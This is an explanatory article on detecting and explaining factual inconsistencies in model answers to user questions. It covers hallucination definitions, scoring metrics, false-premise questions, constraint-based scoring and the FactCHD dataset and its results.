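# Detecting and explaining factual inconsistencies between a user's question and a model's answer

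## What counts as a factual inconsistency in an answer?

A language model's answer is factually inconsistent if it asserts something that the facts rule out. Such an answer can still sound fluent and confident. Suppose a user asks whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are longer, and a model answers "The Pyrenees". This is wrong, because the Alps run for roughly 1,200 kilometres and the Pyrenees for fewer than 500. The wording gives no hint of the error, so a checker has to find both lengths and compare them to catch it.

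A method that does such checking, called a detector, takes a question–answer pair (the user's question and the model's response) and returns a verdict. *FactCHD* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of test cases that includes a similar question, whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher. It formally defines the input as a question Q and a response R, and the output as a sequence A = [l, e], where l is a label, either FACTUAL or NON-FACTUAL, and e is an explanation of the label. For the Pyrenees answer, l should be NON-FACTUAL and e might read: "The Alps are about 1,200 km long and the Pyrenees under 500 km, so the Alps are longer." The statement that needs checking is not marked in the input. The input also contains no evidence, so a detector has to get the relevant facts either from what a model absorbed in training or from an outside source. Many detectors give no explanation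 and return only the label or a number that rises with the likelihood of error.

Factual errors remain common on hard questions, even in the best current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its publisher, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), revised the test in October, dropping questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous or erroneous ones. On the results page for the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The rest were refusals and partial answers.

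The same page also gives a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not how often a user encounters an error. Calculated the same way, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is more than 50%.

Chatbots do better on everyday questions but still make mistakes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but others presented an outdated figure as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. In August, Full Fact (2026) had also reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content circulating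 online, in some cases after the charity had published a correction.

### Conflict with the question, a source or the world

These errors are usually called hallucinations, but the term covers different errors in different studies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the document did not support, even if that part was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent text that is false about the world. All three meanings are still in use. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed definition and that the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

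It helps to sort the uses by what the answer conflicts with. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) separates conflict with the user's input, with context the user has supplied, and with established knowledge of the world. If the user asks whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are longer and the model replies that the Alps are higher, the reply is true but conflicts with the question. If the user pastes in a guidebook page that gives the length of the Pyrenees as 490 kilometres, and the model says the page gives it as 300, the reply conflicts with the source. If the model answers the original question with "the Pyrenees", the reply conflicts with established knowledge, because the Alps are longer.

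An answer can agree with its source and still be false. Suppose a misprint in a guidebook says the Pyrenees are longer than the Alps, and a user asks which range is longer. A model that relies on the guidebook will answer "The Pyrenees", which is false but matches the source. The answer "The Alps" is true, though it contradicts the guidebook. Whether either answer is a mistake depends on whether the user wanted to know what the guidebook says or which range is actually longer.

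Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user supplies a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should state in advance which body of facts determines what is true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the answer is then labeled true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but not if claims are merely unknown. This doesn't settle which body of facts to choose, and perhaps no definition could,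 but it lets readers see which one was chosen.

When a question comes without a document, the natural standard for checking the answer is the facts of the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "factual inconsistency" in this sense, for generated text that contradicts established world knowledge. One of Liu and colleagues' worked examples shows how strict this standard is. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model names Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The remark about the novels is true, but the answer as a whole is a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse.

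### Contradiction and lack of support

An answer can depart from a text by contradicting it or by going beyond it. Surveys call contradiction of the source intrinsic hallucination. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe extrinsic hallucination as output that nobody can verify from the source or from external knowledge bases. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate the difference with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the stored answer. An answer that names the correct author but adds that the manuscript was complete in 1797 goes beyond the stored answer, which has no date, though Alansari and Luqman point out that the date may well be right.

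A claim is "unsupported" if a given text doesn't back it up, but it can still be true. Whether lack of support is a fault depends on the task. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into eleven types, reserves its "baseless information" category for tasks that require strict adherence to the given context. This seems right, because a summary of a contract should include only information from the contract, while an answer about mountain ranges is no worse for correctly adding that Mont Blanc is in the Alps.

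False claims are harder to separate from unverifiable ones when a model invents something. Alansari and Luqman give the example of an answer naming "Sarah Collins in 2022" as the first person to travel to Mars. They classify it as fabrication, their category for claims that nobody can verify. But the claim is plainly false, because nobody has been to Mars. A checker with general knowledge can establish this even though no reference work has an entry denying that Sarah Collins went there.

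Factual inconsistency can be defined precisely in terms of entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true. The premise contradicts the hypothesis if they cannot both be true. Otherwise, the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "The Alps are longer than the Pyrenees" entails "The Pyrenees are shorter than the Alps", contradicts "The Pyrenees are the longer range", and does not determine whether "Mont Blanc is the highest peak in the Alps" is true.

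Entailment depends on direction. The two lengths in kilometres entail that the Alps are longer, but the fact that the Alps are longer does not entail the two lengths. When researchers check an answer against a reference, they usually make the reference the premise and the answer the hypothesis. They can give both to an entailment model, which other researchers have trained to recognise the relation. The model returns a probability that the premise entails the answer, and the user picks a cut-off, often 0.5, below which the answer counts as not entailed. Because the model compares the answer only with the premise, true and false remarks about Mont Blanc can both get a low probability when the premise is unrelated to them.

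### Faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas

Two criteria for judging an answer follow from this. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write both as formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, a study of how researchers label test answers. Let S be the reference, typically a short answer stored with the question, and let c be a claim, a single checkable statement in the response R. The notation S ⊨ c means "S entails c", S ⊭ c means "S does not entail c", and S ⊨ ¬c means "S contradicts c". In both formulas, y = 1 marks a hallucination.

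**Faithfulness:** y_faith = 1 if R contains a claim c such that S ⊭ c; otherwise y_faith = 0.

An answer R is factually inconsistent (y_fact = 1) if it contains a claim that contradicts S, or a specific claim that is false. Otherwise, y_fact = 0.

A specific claim contains a date, name, number or other identifiable detail. To decide whether it is false, the person labelling the answer checks the reference first, then outside sources if the reference does not settle the matter. A claim contradicts the reference if it directly conflicts with a statement in the reference; the labeller does not have to derive a formal negation.

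With "The Alps" as the reference, read as a reply to the question, there are four cases to consider.

| Case | Response | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct core answer alone | "The Alps." | 0 | 0 |
| Correct core, false detail | "The Alps, whose highest peak is the Matterhorn." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong core answer | "The Pyrenees." | 1 | 1 |
| Correct core, true detail missing from the reference | "The Alps, whose highest peak is Mont Blanc." | 1 | 0 |

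Faithfulness and factual correctness give different results only for the Mont Blanc answer. Both this answer and the Matterhorn answer fail on faithfulness because the reference contains nothing about peaks, regardless of whether the added detail is true. The Mont Blanc answer passes on factual correctness because its added detail is true, while the Matterhorn answer fails because its detail is false, even though its core is correct.

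If the reference is true, every answer that fails factual correctness also fails faithfulness, because a true reference cannot entail a false claim. Answers that fail only faithfulness contain nothing false, but they include true claims that the reference does not entail. Longer answers have more room for such claims, so the gap between the two measures probably widens with length.

The formula for factual correctness works only if the reference answers are correct. If the reference is mistakenly given as "The Pyrenees", the response "The Pyrenees" passes faithfulness but fails factual correctness, because it is specific and false. The response "The Alps" fails both, because it contradicts the reference, and the formula counts any such contradiction as an error. If the formula is taken literally, both possible answers to the question therefore fail factual correctness.

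Valjakka and colleagues label "I am not sure" 0 under factual correctness because it contains no specific false claim, even if it is unhelpful. They treat a vague or incomplete answer the same way unless it contradicts the reference. Hedged answers are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true", and their definition would cover a hedged claim only if it is falsifiable, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". Factual correctness is a narrow measure. A model that declines every question would never be marked wrong, and an answer with one wrong date among twenty correct statements gets the same label as the wrong answer "The Pyrenees".

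### How to score a detector

Researchers test a detector on question–answer pairs that already have a verdict, called the reference label, which they treat as correct for the test. For example, 20 of 100 answers might be wrong according to the reference labels, while the detector flags 24.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
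| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detector's output matches the labels on 16 + 72 = 88 answers, an accuracy of 88%. A detector that never flags anything would still reach 80%, so researchers tend to prefer scores that focus on the errors.

**Precision** is the share of flagged answers that are wrong: 16/24, or 67%. **Recall** is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: 16/20, or 80%. Each is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Flagging all 100 answers would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. **F1** combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

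F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The F1 score depends on which class counts as positive. Chen and colleagues treat NON-FACTUAL as the positive class, as the calculation here does. If right answers were the positive class, the same table would give an F1 of 0.92. The score also depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the test set. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.33 here, but 0.67 on a set in which half the answers are wrong, so an F1 of 0.70 can be respectable on one dataset and barely better than flagging every answer on another.

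**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits detectors that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 50%. We can also calculate AUROC from the table for a detector with only two scores, flagged and not flagged. The 20 wrong and 80 right answers form 1,600 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 16 × 72 = 1,152 pairs, the two tie in 16 × 8 + 4 × 72 = 416, and the right answer has the higher score in the remaining 32. AUROC is therefore (1,152 + 208)/1,600, or 85%. The calculation is the same for graded scores, but with fewer ties. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a cut-off, which is convenient, but anyone using the detector must still choose one.

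**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two labellers, whether two people or a person and a program, after taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce. The detector flags 24% of answers and the labels mark 20% as wrong. If the two were unrelated, they would agree that an answer is wrong in 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of cases and that it is right in 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, which makes 65.6% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

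κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

Perfect agreement gives 1. The detector that never flags anything, for all its 80% accuracy, gets 0.

Precision is the score least likely to stay the same between a test and ordinary use, because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the detector still catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If 12% of answers are wrong, roughly the share for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis questions, its precision drops from 67% to 52%. If 1% are wrong, it raises about twelve false alarms for every error it catches, even though its recall and AUROC are unchanged.

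## Why does a detector need to see the question?

Whether an answer is correct can depend on words that appear only in the question. "The Pyrenees" is wrong if the user asked whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are longer, and right if the user asked which mountains separate France from Spain. Without the question, a detector has no claim to check. Chen, Song and colleagues, who built FactCHD, ran an experiment with the question removed to measure how much worse detection became. Full sentences can also depend on the question. *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements* (2024) gives the example "She'd rather have water", which means "no" if the question was whether Sandy wanted coffee.

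One remedy is to merge the question and the answer into a single statement. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) trained a model to do this in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*. The model turns a question about who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place* and the answer "Ted Danson" into "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". An entailment model can then compare that sentence with a passage.

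Merging the question and answer into one claim sometimes goes wrong. In one case the question was how old the US vice president is, and the answer was "Mike Pence". The converter wrote that Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States, which was true at the time but not about age. For this reason, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires a rewritten claim to have the same meaning on its own as it had alongside the question.

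### True statements that do not answer the question

A response can be entirely true and still not answer the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test in which models respond to requests about a long document. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the response doesn't give the reasons the user asked for.

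A model could get a high factuality score by always responding like this. Jacovi and colleagues therefore use LLM judges (language models prompted to grade other models' output) to check separately whether each response addresses the request. A response that doesn't counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same rule.

Other responses answer a different question from the one the user asked. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about scholarly papers, describes a researcher who asked for a paper's most influential sources, meaning the works its author relied on most. The model instead wrote about unspecified sources from other disciplines.

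Even a detector that sees the question can't always tell what the user meant. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a hand check of 30 verdicts by an LLM judge found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer assumed that the user wanted to know who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model had replied that the boy and girl have no names. The judge accepted this answer even though it didn't match the reference. The error is understandable, since the model's reading of the question was the more obvious one.

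### Answers that drop a condition

Questions often contain several conditions, and an answer can meet most of them without meeting all. In an example from Chen, Choi and Durrett, the question is which naval base fell to the Normans, but in the passage the base of Dyrrachium falls to the Byzantines. A question-answering system replied "Dyrrachium", which is a naval base that fell, but not to the Normans. The entailment model rejected the statement that combined the question and answer, "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans", because the passage did not support it. Across questions that their passages could not answer, the model rejected 78.5% of the proposed answers. It also accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions.

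In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) introduce FAITHQA, a test of such failures with 20,068 queries. They call the failure "intent hallucination" and divide it into omission, where the model ignores part of the query, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the query does not contain.

The omission part of FAITHQA has 5,000 queries: 3,000 ask for lists of things that meet several factual conditions, and 2,000 ask for stories or poems that follow set rules. In the other 15,068 queries, the user asks the model to work with several texts, such as three news articles, but one is missing, and a good response points this out. So only about 15% of FAITHQA consists of factual questions, and most of it tests whether a model notices a missing text. GPT-4 wrote the queries, and a language model and then human experts checked them.

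The constraint score, which Hao and colleagues designed to grade the responses, works as follows:

1. A language model checks that the query includes all the material it refers to. If something is missing, the process stops and the model asks for it.
2. The model identifies the query's subject, action and context, then splits the query into constraints, each a single requirement.
3. It sorts the constraints by importance. Subjects, actions, places and times are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Quantities and qualifiers are important, with a weight of 2. Anything else, such as an exclusion, is optional, with a weight of 1.
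4. It marks each constraint as met or not met, adds up the weights of those met, divides by the total weight and multiplies by 10.

If M, I and O are the numbers of mandatory, important and optional constraints, and m, i and o are the numbers met, then:

CS = 10 × (3m + 2i + o) / (3M + 2I + O)

One FAITHQA query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. Suppose a model lists Juan Sebastián Elcano, Olivier van Noort and Ferdinand Magellan. Magellan was born in Portugal. A reasonable way to score the list is:

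| Constraint | Kind | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | Subject | 3 | Yes |
| Sailed around the world | Action | 3 | Yes |
| Before the 18th century | Time | 3 | Yes |
| Not born in England or Portugal | Place | 3 | No |
| Three names | Quantity | 2 | Yes |
| European | Qualifier | 2 | Yes |

The weights add up to 16 and those met to 13, so the score is 10 × 13/16, or 8.1. But the condition on birthplace is also an exclusion, and giving it a weight of 1 raises the score to 10 × 13/14, or 9.3. Hao and colleagues treat 9 or more as strong adherence and 7 to 8 as partial. Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition got home, so a strict judge would also fail the list on sailing around the world. That would lower the first score to 10 × 10/16, or 6.3, in the range they call a major hallucination. The result therefore depends heavily on how the model classifies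 and reads each condition.

Hao and colleagues had five paid students grade 1,000 responses from the omission part to check the constraint score against human judgment. The mean squared error between the constraint score and the students' scores was 0.50, a typical gap of about 0.7 points out of 10. The error was 4.72, a typical gap of about 2.2 points, for a language model that simply rated how well each response addressed the query.

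This comparison favours the constraint score, because the students also graded by splitting queries into constraints and adding up those met. It shows that a model can apply this method much as people do, but not that people grading in their own way would reach similar scores. It also covers none of the queries with missing texts.

The results come from seven models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, each tested on samples of 150 queries. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best, and a perfect response scores 10.

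| Part | Task | Queries | Perfect responses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Factual lists | 3,000 | 20–57% | 6.7–8.9 |
| Omission | Stories | 1,000 | 8–38% | 5.9–8.0 |
| Omission | Poems | 1,000 | 7–60% | 5.5–9.0 |
| Misinterpretation | Judging a response | 3,210 | 7–29% | 4.5–5.9 |
| Misinterpretation | Relating articles | 5,929 | 7–22% | 5.4–7.2 |
| Misinterpretation | Summarising and comparing articles | 5,929 | 4–11% | 6.1–7.9 |

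The last row shows a weakness of weighted averages. GPT-4o gave a perfect response to only 6% of these queries, yet its mean score was 7.6. A response can meet most of the constraints and still discuss an article that the model made up.

Hao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as constraints are added. On the factual lists, the share of perfect responses was lower for the harder queries in 16 of 21 model-topic combinations and higher in the other five. The harder queries also tended to be about less familiar subjects, so the number of constraints may not be the only cause.

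They then fact-checked the imperfect lists. Depending on the model and topic, 14% to 98% of these contained no factual error, so a detector that only verified statements would have passed them. For every topic and difficulty, GPT-4o's imperfect lists contained factual errors more often than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a fact-check would catch a larger share of them. This seems to contradict their claim that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow.

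*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) has since applied the idea to agents that search and write reports, measuring how many of the user's restrictions they neglect.

### When the question itself contains an error

The question "Why did David Trimble win the 1999 Nobel Peace Prize?" assumes that Trimble won in 1999, but he shared the 1998 prize with John Hume. If a model answers "For his part in the Northern Ireland peace process", it gives the right reason for the award. A detector given only this answer would pass it, and the user would still have the wrong year.

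*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) studies such questions. The researchers took verified facts, replaced one element with a wrong one of the same type, such as 1999 for 1998, and wrote the false claim into a new question. Two people checked every question, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The dataset, MisFactQA, has 1,140 questions with three kinds of error. The Trimble question has a false premise. In a contradictory version, the user says that he won in 1998 and then asks why he won in 1999. A compound version adds another error, that he won the literature prize.

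To separate the effect of the error from gaps in knowledge, they wrote correct and faulty questions from the same facts. Accuracy fell sharply on the faulty ones:

| Model | Correct question | Contradiction | Compound error | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 32% | 19% | 16% |

Contradictions are easier to notice than plausible false premises because both conflicting claims are in the question, whereas a model needs outside knowledge to spot a false premise. A warning that the question might contain errors raised Llama's accuracy on false premises from 12% to 43% in a smaller sample, but left Qwen2.5-7B's at 12%.

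Accuracy here measures whether a model objects to errors in the question as well as whether its own statements are true, so these falls don't mean that the models stated more falsehoods. For example, one question gives the wrong field and the wrong year for the chemist William Lipscomb's Nobel Prize, then asks why he won. The model correctly replied that he won for his studies of the structure of boranes, but the grader marked the answer wrong because it corrected neither error.

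Wang, Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy called DEDUCE, in which a model splits the question into claims, checks each one and looks for contradictions between them. The model then plans how to correct the errors, reviews the plan, and answers. On MisFactQA, DEDUCE raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30% to 70% and cut the share of responses that accepted or ignored the error from 57% to 11%. A simpler method, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, brought accuracy to 64%. The larger DeepSeek-V3 rose from 70% to 84% with examples alone and to 85% with DEDUCE.

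An LLM judge graded these responses. It agreed closely with people on accuracy (Cohen's kappa of 0.94 on a sample of 100), though the researchers first removed the cases on which the two human graders disagreed.

Newer models also have trouble with false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) has 350 open-ended questions on quantum computing and 350 with a false premise, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81% on the open-ended set and 65% on the false-premise set, and all nine models listed did worse on false premises. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one small model built to run on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable model.

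Every question in MisFactQA contains an error, so a detector that challenges every premise would do well on it, even though most real questions don't contain errors. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. They compared methods on faulty and sound questions, and the methods that caught more false premises tended to reject more true ones.

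Fact-checking was the weak point. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false premises in one set of simple factual questions, but also 24% of the true ones. If 13% of questions had a false premise, only about 37% of its objections would be justified. On questions about cancer, it rejected 69% of the true premises. When Wang, Shwartz and Gonen weighted their results to reflect a 13% rate of false premises, simply answering the question scored better than any of the special methods.

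A model's confidence in its answer is little help in detecting a false premise in the question. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which had false premises. Confidence separated the two halves with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave an AUROC of at most 0.67.

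### Is an omission a factual error?

Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out makes an answer factually inconsistent. Hao and colleagues count any omitted condition as hallucination, even if every statement in the response is true. The detection prompt in *MedHallu* (2025), a test of medical answers, also includes misreading the question and incomplete information, defined there as saying what is false without giving the correct information. The argument for this view is that such omissions can misinform the user. Someone who asked for explorers born outside Portugal and got Magellan will probably believe he was born elsewhere.

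The opposing view is that an omission isn't a statement, so no fact can contradict it. The factual correctness standard of Valjakka and colleagues fits this view, since an incomplete answer passes if it contains nothing false. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, with a judge prompt that counts an answer to a different question as hallucination but doesn't count an omission as one. Not counting omissions is also practical, because every answer leaves something out and labellers would otherwise have to decide which omissions matter.

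The FACTS rule treats answering the request as part of following instructions but counts a failure to do so as inaccurate, so a low score can mean either fabricated content or an evasive answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* has separate codes for incomplete and incorrect answers and applies both where both fit. This seems better, because the two faults need different remedies. Incompleteness matters to readers, as all ten experts in that study raised some form of it without prompting.

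Merging the question and answer into a statement clarifies many of the disputed cases. A plain list that includes Magellan becomes the claim that he was not born in Portugal, and the answer about Trimble becomes the claim that he won the 1999 prize. Both claims are false. Merging produces no false claim from a poem with three stanzas instead of four, or from a vague remark about a company's revenue, so these are failures to follow instructions.

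The remaining difficulty is that an answer can include the very fact that makes it wrong. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the explorer query, it listed Magellan but added that he was originally from Portugal. That answer breaks the user's condition even though it correctly states where he was from.

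## What does a dataset of labelled and explained answers look like?

Testing the full task requires question–answer pairs with both a verdict and a reason. FactCHD, which Chen and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024, uses this format. In one example they used as a template, the question is how many children the head of government had in the country where the distributor of *The Killer Inside Me* is located. The response is that John F. Kennedy had two. The label is NON-FACTUAL, and the explanation goes from the film to Warner Bros., the United States, Kennedy, and finally his four children. A written sequence of facts like this is called an evidence chain.

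Hardly anyone would ask such a question, and it has no single answer, because the United States has had more than forty presidents. The question is odd because of how Chen and colleagues built the dataset.

### Turning stored facts into questions and answers

The questions that combine several facts come from knowledge graphs, databases in which each fact is a triple such as "Yao Ming, spouse, Ye Li". Chen and colleagues took 438 kinds of relation from Wikidata, a general database that volunteers edit, and PrimeKG, a medical one. They then moved from fact to linked fact to collect small groups of triples. The simpler questions come from five existing fact-checking datasets, including FEVER, whose claims are labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. The result has four patterns:

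| Pattern | Example question | Wrong answer | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact ("vanilla") | Was the Renaissance a period in European history? | It was not. | 31,986 | 4,451 |
| Multi-hop | When did the university that Yao Ming's wife attended open? | March 1954 (it was November 1952) | 8,209 | 1,013 |
| Comparison | Who is taller, Chris Paul or Franklin D. Roosevelt? | Chris Paul | 5,691 | 706 |
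| Set operation | Which English-language films did Tom Cruise produce and Hans Zimmer score? | *Top Gun* and *Jerry Maguire* | 5,497 | 790 |

Chen and colleagues wrote some questions by hand, had open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna answer them, and marked the wrong answers to see what real errors look like. They then gave ChatGPT a group of triples and told it to write a question, a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. The instructions said the incorrect answer could invent information, misunderstand the question, reason badly, or be too general or too specific. An answer that is too general could be true and still be labelled NON-FACTUAL. The researchers compared sample outputs with the real errors and revised the instructions, aiming for a match of at least 95% before they produced the full dataset.

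The single-fact examples were built in the opposite direction, starting from the answer. The answer was a claim from a fact-checking dataset, and ChatGPT wrote only a question to go with it. Single facts make up 64% of the test set, so most of the answers the detector has to judge were not written by a language model.

ChatGPT also wrote the evidence chains. It received the question, the answer, the underlying facts and the correct label, and had to justify the label. The chains therefore don't record how anyone found the errors.

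A program that measures similarity of meaning then removed 1,542 near-duplicates from the training set and 832 from the test set. Annotators working in groups of three discarded another 565 training items and 258 test items with faulty labels, patterns or chains. That left 51,383 items for training and 6,960 for testing. On the remaining test items, the annotators' agreement was 0.858 by Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two labellers. This is high, but Chen and colleagues calculated it after discarding the rejected items, so agreement on the original set was probably lower.

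Some labels are also correct only relative to the group of facts that ChatGPT received. In one worked example, Zambia counts as the country with the highest fertility rate in 1999 because its rate was the highest "among all the countries listed", although Niger's was higher.

### Scores for the verdict and the explanation

FactCHD scores the verdict and the explanation separately. The verdict score, FactCls, is an F1 with NON-FACTUAL as the positive class. Chen and colleagues call it "micro F1", which can also mean a version equal to accuracy. But one model scores below 6, which they attribute to its failure to detect non-factual answers. A score that low is much more plausible as an F1 on those answers than as 6% accuracy on a balanced two-way test.

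The explanation score, ExpMatch, measures how far a detector's wording overlaps with the stored evidence chain. It divides each explanation into a body, which has the factual reasoning, and a head and tail, which have stock phrases such as "Therefore, there is an incorrect conclusion in this query and response". The body score is an F1 on single words. Its precision is the share of the detector's words that also occur in the stored body, and its recall is the share of the stored body's words that the detector used. The head and tail get a ROUGE-L score, which depends on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The two parts then combine as a weighted average:

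ExpMatch = 0.7 × body overlap + 0.3 × head-and-tail overlap

Suppose the stored explanation for the Kennedy answer is shortened to "The answer is incorrect. John F. Kennedy had 4 children." A detector misses the error and outputs "The answer is correct. John F. Kennedy had 2 children." The bodies share five of their six words, for a score of 0.83, and the openings share three of four, for 0.75. ExpMatch is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.81. The detector's explanation scores high despite its wrong verdict and wrong number, which can happen with any measure based on shared words. Only an output with no verdict automatically gets 0.

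These are the main results, on a scale of 0 to 100. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The tuned models had extra training on FactCHD's training set.

| Method | Verdict (F1) | Explanation (ExpMatch) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, no examples | 5.77 | 29.41 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, four examples | 30.25 | 43.02 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 52.82 | 24.03 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 61.04 | 41.96 |
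| GPT-3.5 with a search engine | 68.63 | 42.37 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned | 74.73 | 53.71 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned, with Wikipedia passages | 75.86 | 54.58 |
| Truth-Triangulator | 78.15 | 52.52 |

The verdict and explanation scores often diverge. Without examples, Llama-2-7B-chat had the worst verdict score but the best explanation score of the five models tested. Four examples raised the explanation score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 19.57 to 44.45, but raised its verdict score only from 50.98 to 52.88. The examples probably helped the model imitate the wording of the stored chains more than they helped it check facts.

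### Comparing the results with blind flagging

Chen and colleagues describe the two classes as balanced, so a detector would get an F1 of about 67 by flagging every answer. GPT-3.5 scored lower than this both without examples and with four. More generally, if a detector knows nothing and flags a share q of the answers at random, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is q, so:

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

Flagging half the answers at random gives a score of 50, and flagging 3% at random gives about 5.7, close to Llama-2-7B-chat's score without examples. A very low score may therefore mean only that a model rarely labels answers NON-FACTUAL.

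GPT-3.5's F1 score alone doesn't show that it was worse than useless, because detectors with the same F1 can have very different accuracies. Suppose a test has 50 wrong and 50 right answers, and a detector flags 18 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Its F1 is 53, about the same as GPT-3.5's, and its accuracy is 68%. Another detector with the same F1 could have an accuracy below 40%.

Random flagging on a balanced set gives an expected F1 no higher than 67, so Llama-2-7B-chat's 74.73 after tuning shows some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Much of its rise from 5.77 could still come from flagging more often. Truth-Triangulator's F1 of 78.15 corresponds to an accuracy between 72% and 82%, depending on its mix of misses and false alarms. That is well above chance, but its verdict would still be wrong for roughly one answer in four or five.

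Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters clearly improved the untuned models but made little difference to the tuned ones, so Chen and colleagues doubted that training still larger detectors would help much.

Later work on FactCHD reports accuracy, which is easier to interpret because guessing gets 50%. *HuDEx* (2025) reports 70.3% for its own detector, which also explains its verdicts, and 59.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B is a general model roughly ten times the size of those that Chen and colleagues tuned, but it scored only 9.4 points above guessing.

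### Gold evidence and missing questions

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the input to a tuned model. In one, they gave Alpaca-7B the facts behind each item, which they call gold evidence. In the other, they removed the question. The figures are F1 scores for the verdict.

| Pattern | Question and answer | With gold evidence | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 73.16 | 82.68 | 39.00 |
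| Multi-hop | 63.34 | 96.10 | 10.04 |
| Comparison | 69.92 | 70.50 | 9.24 |
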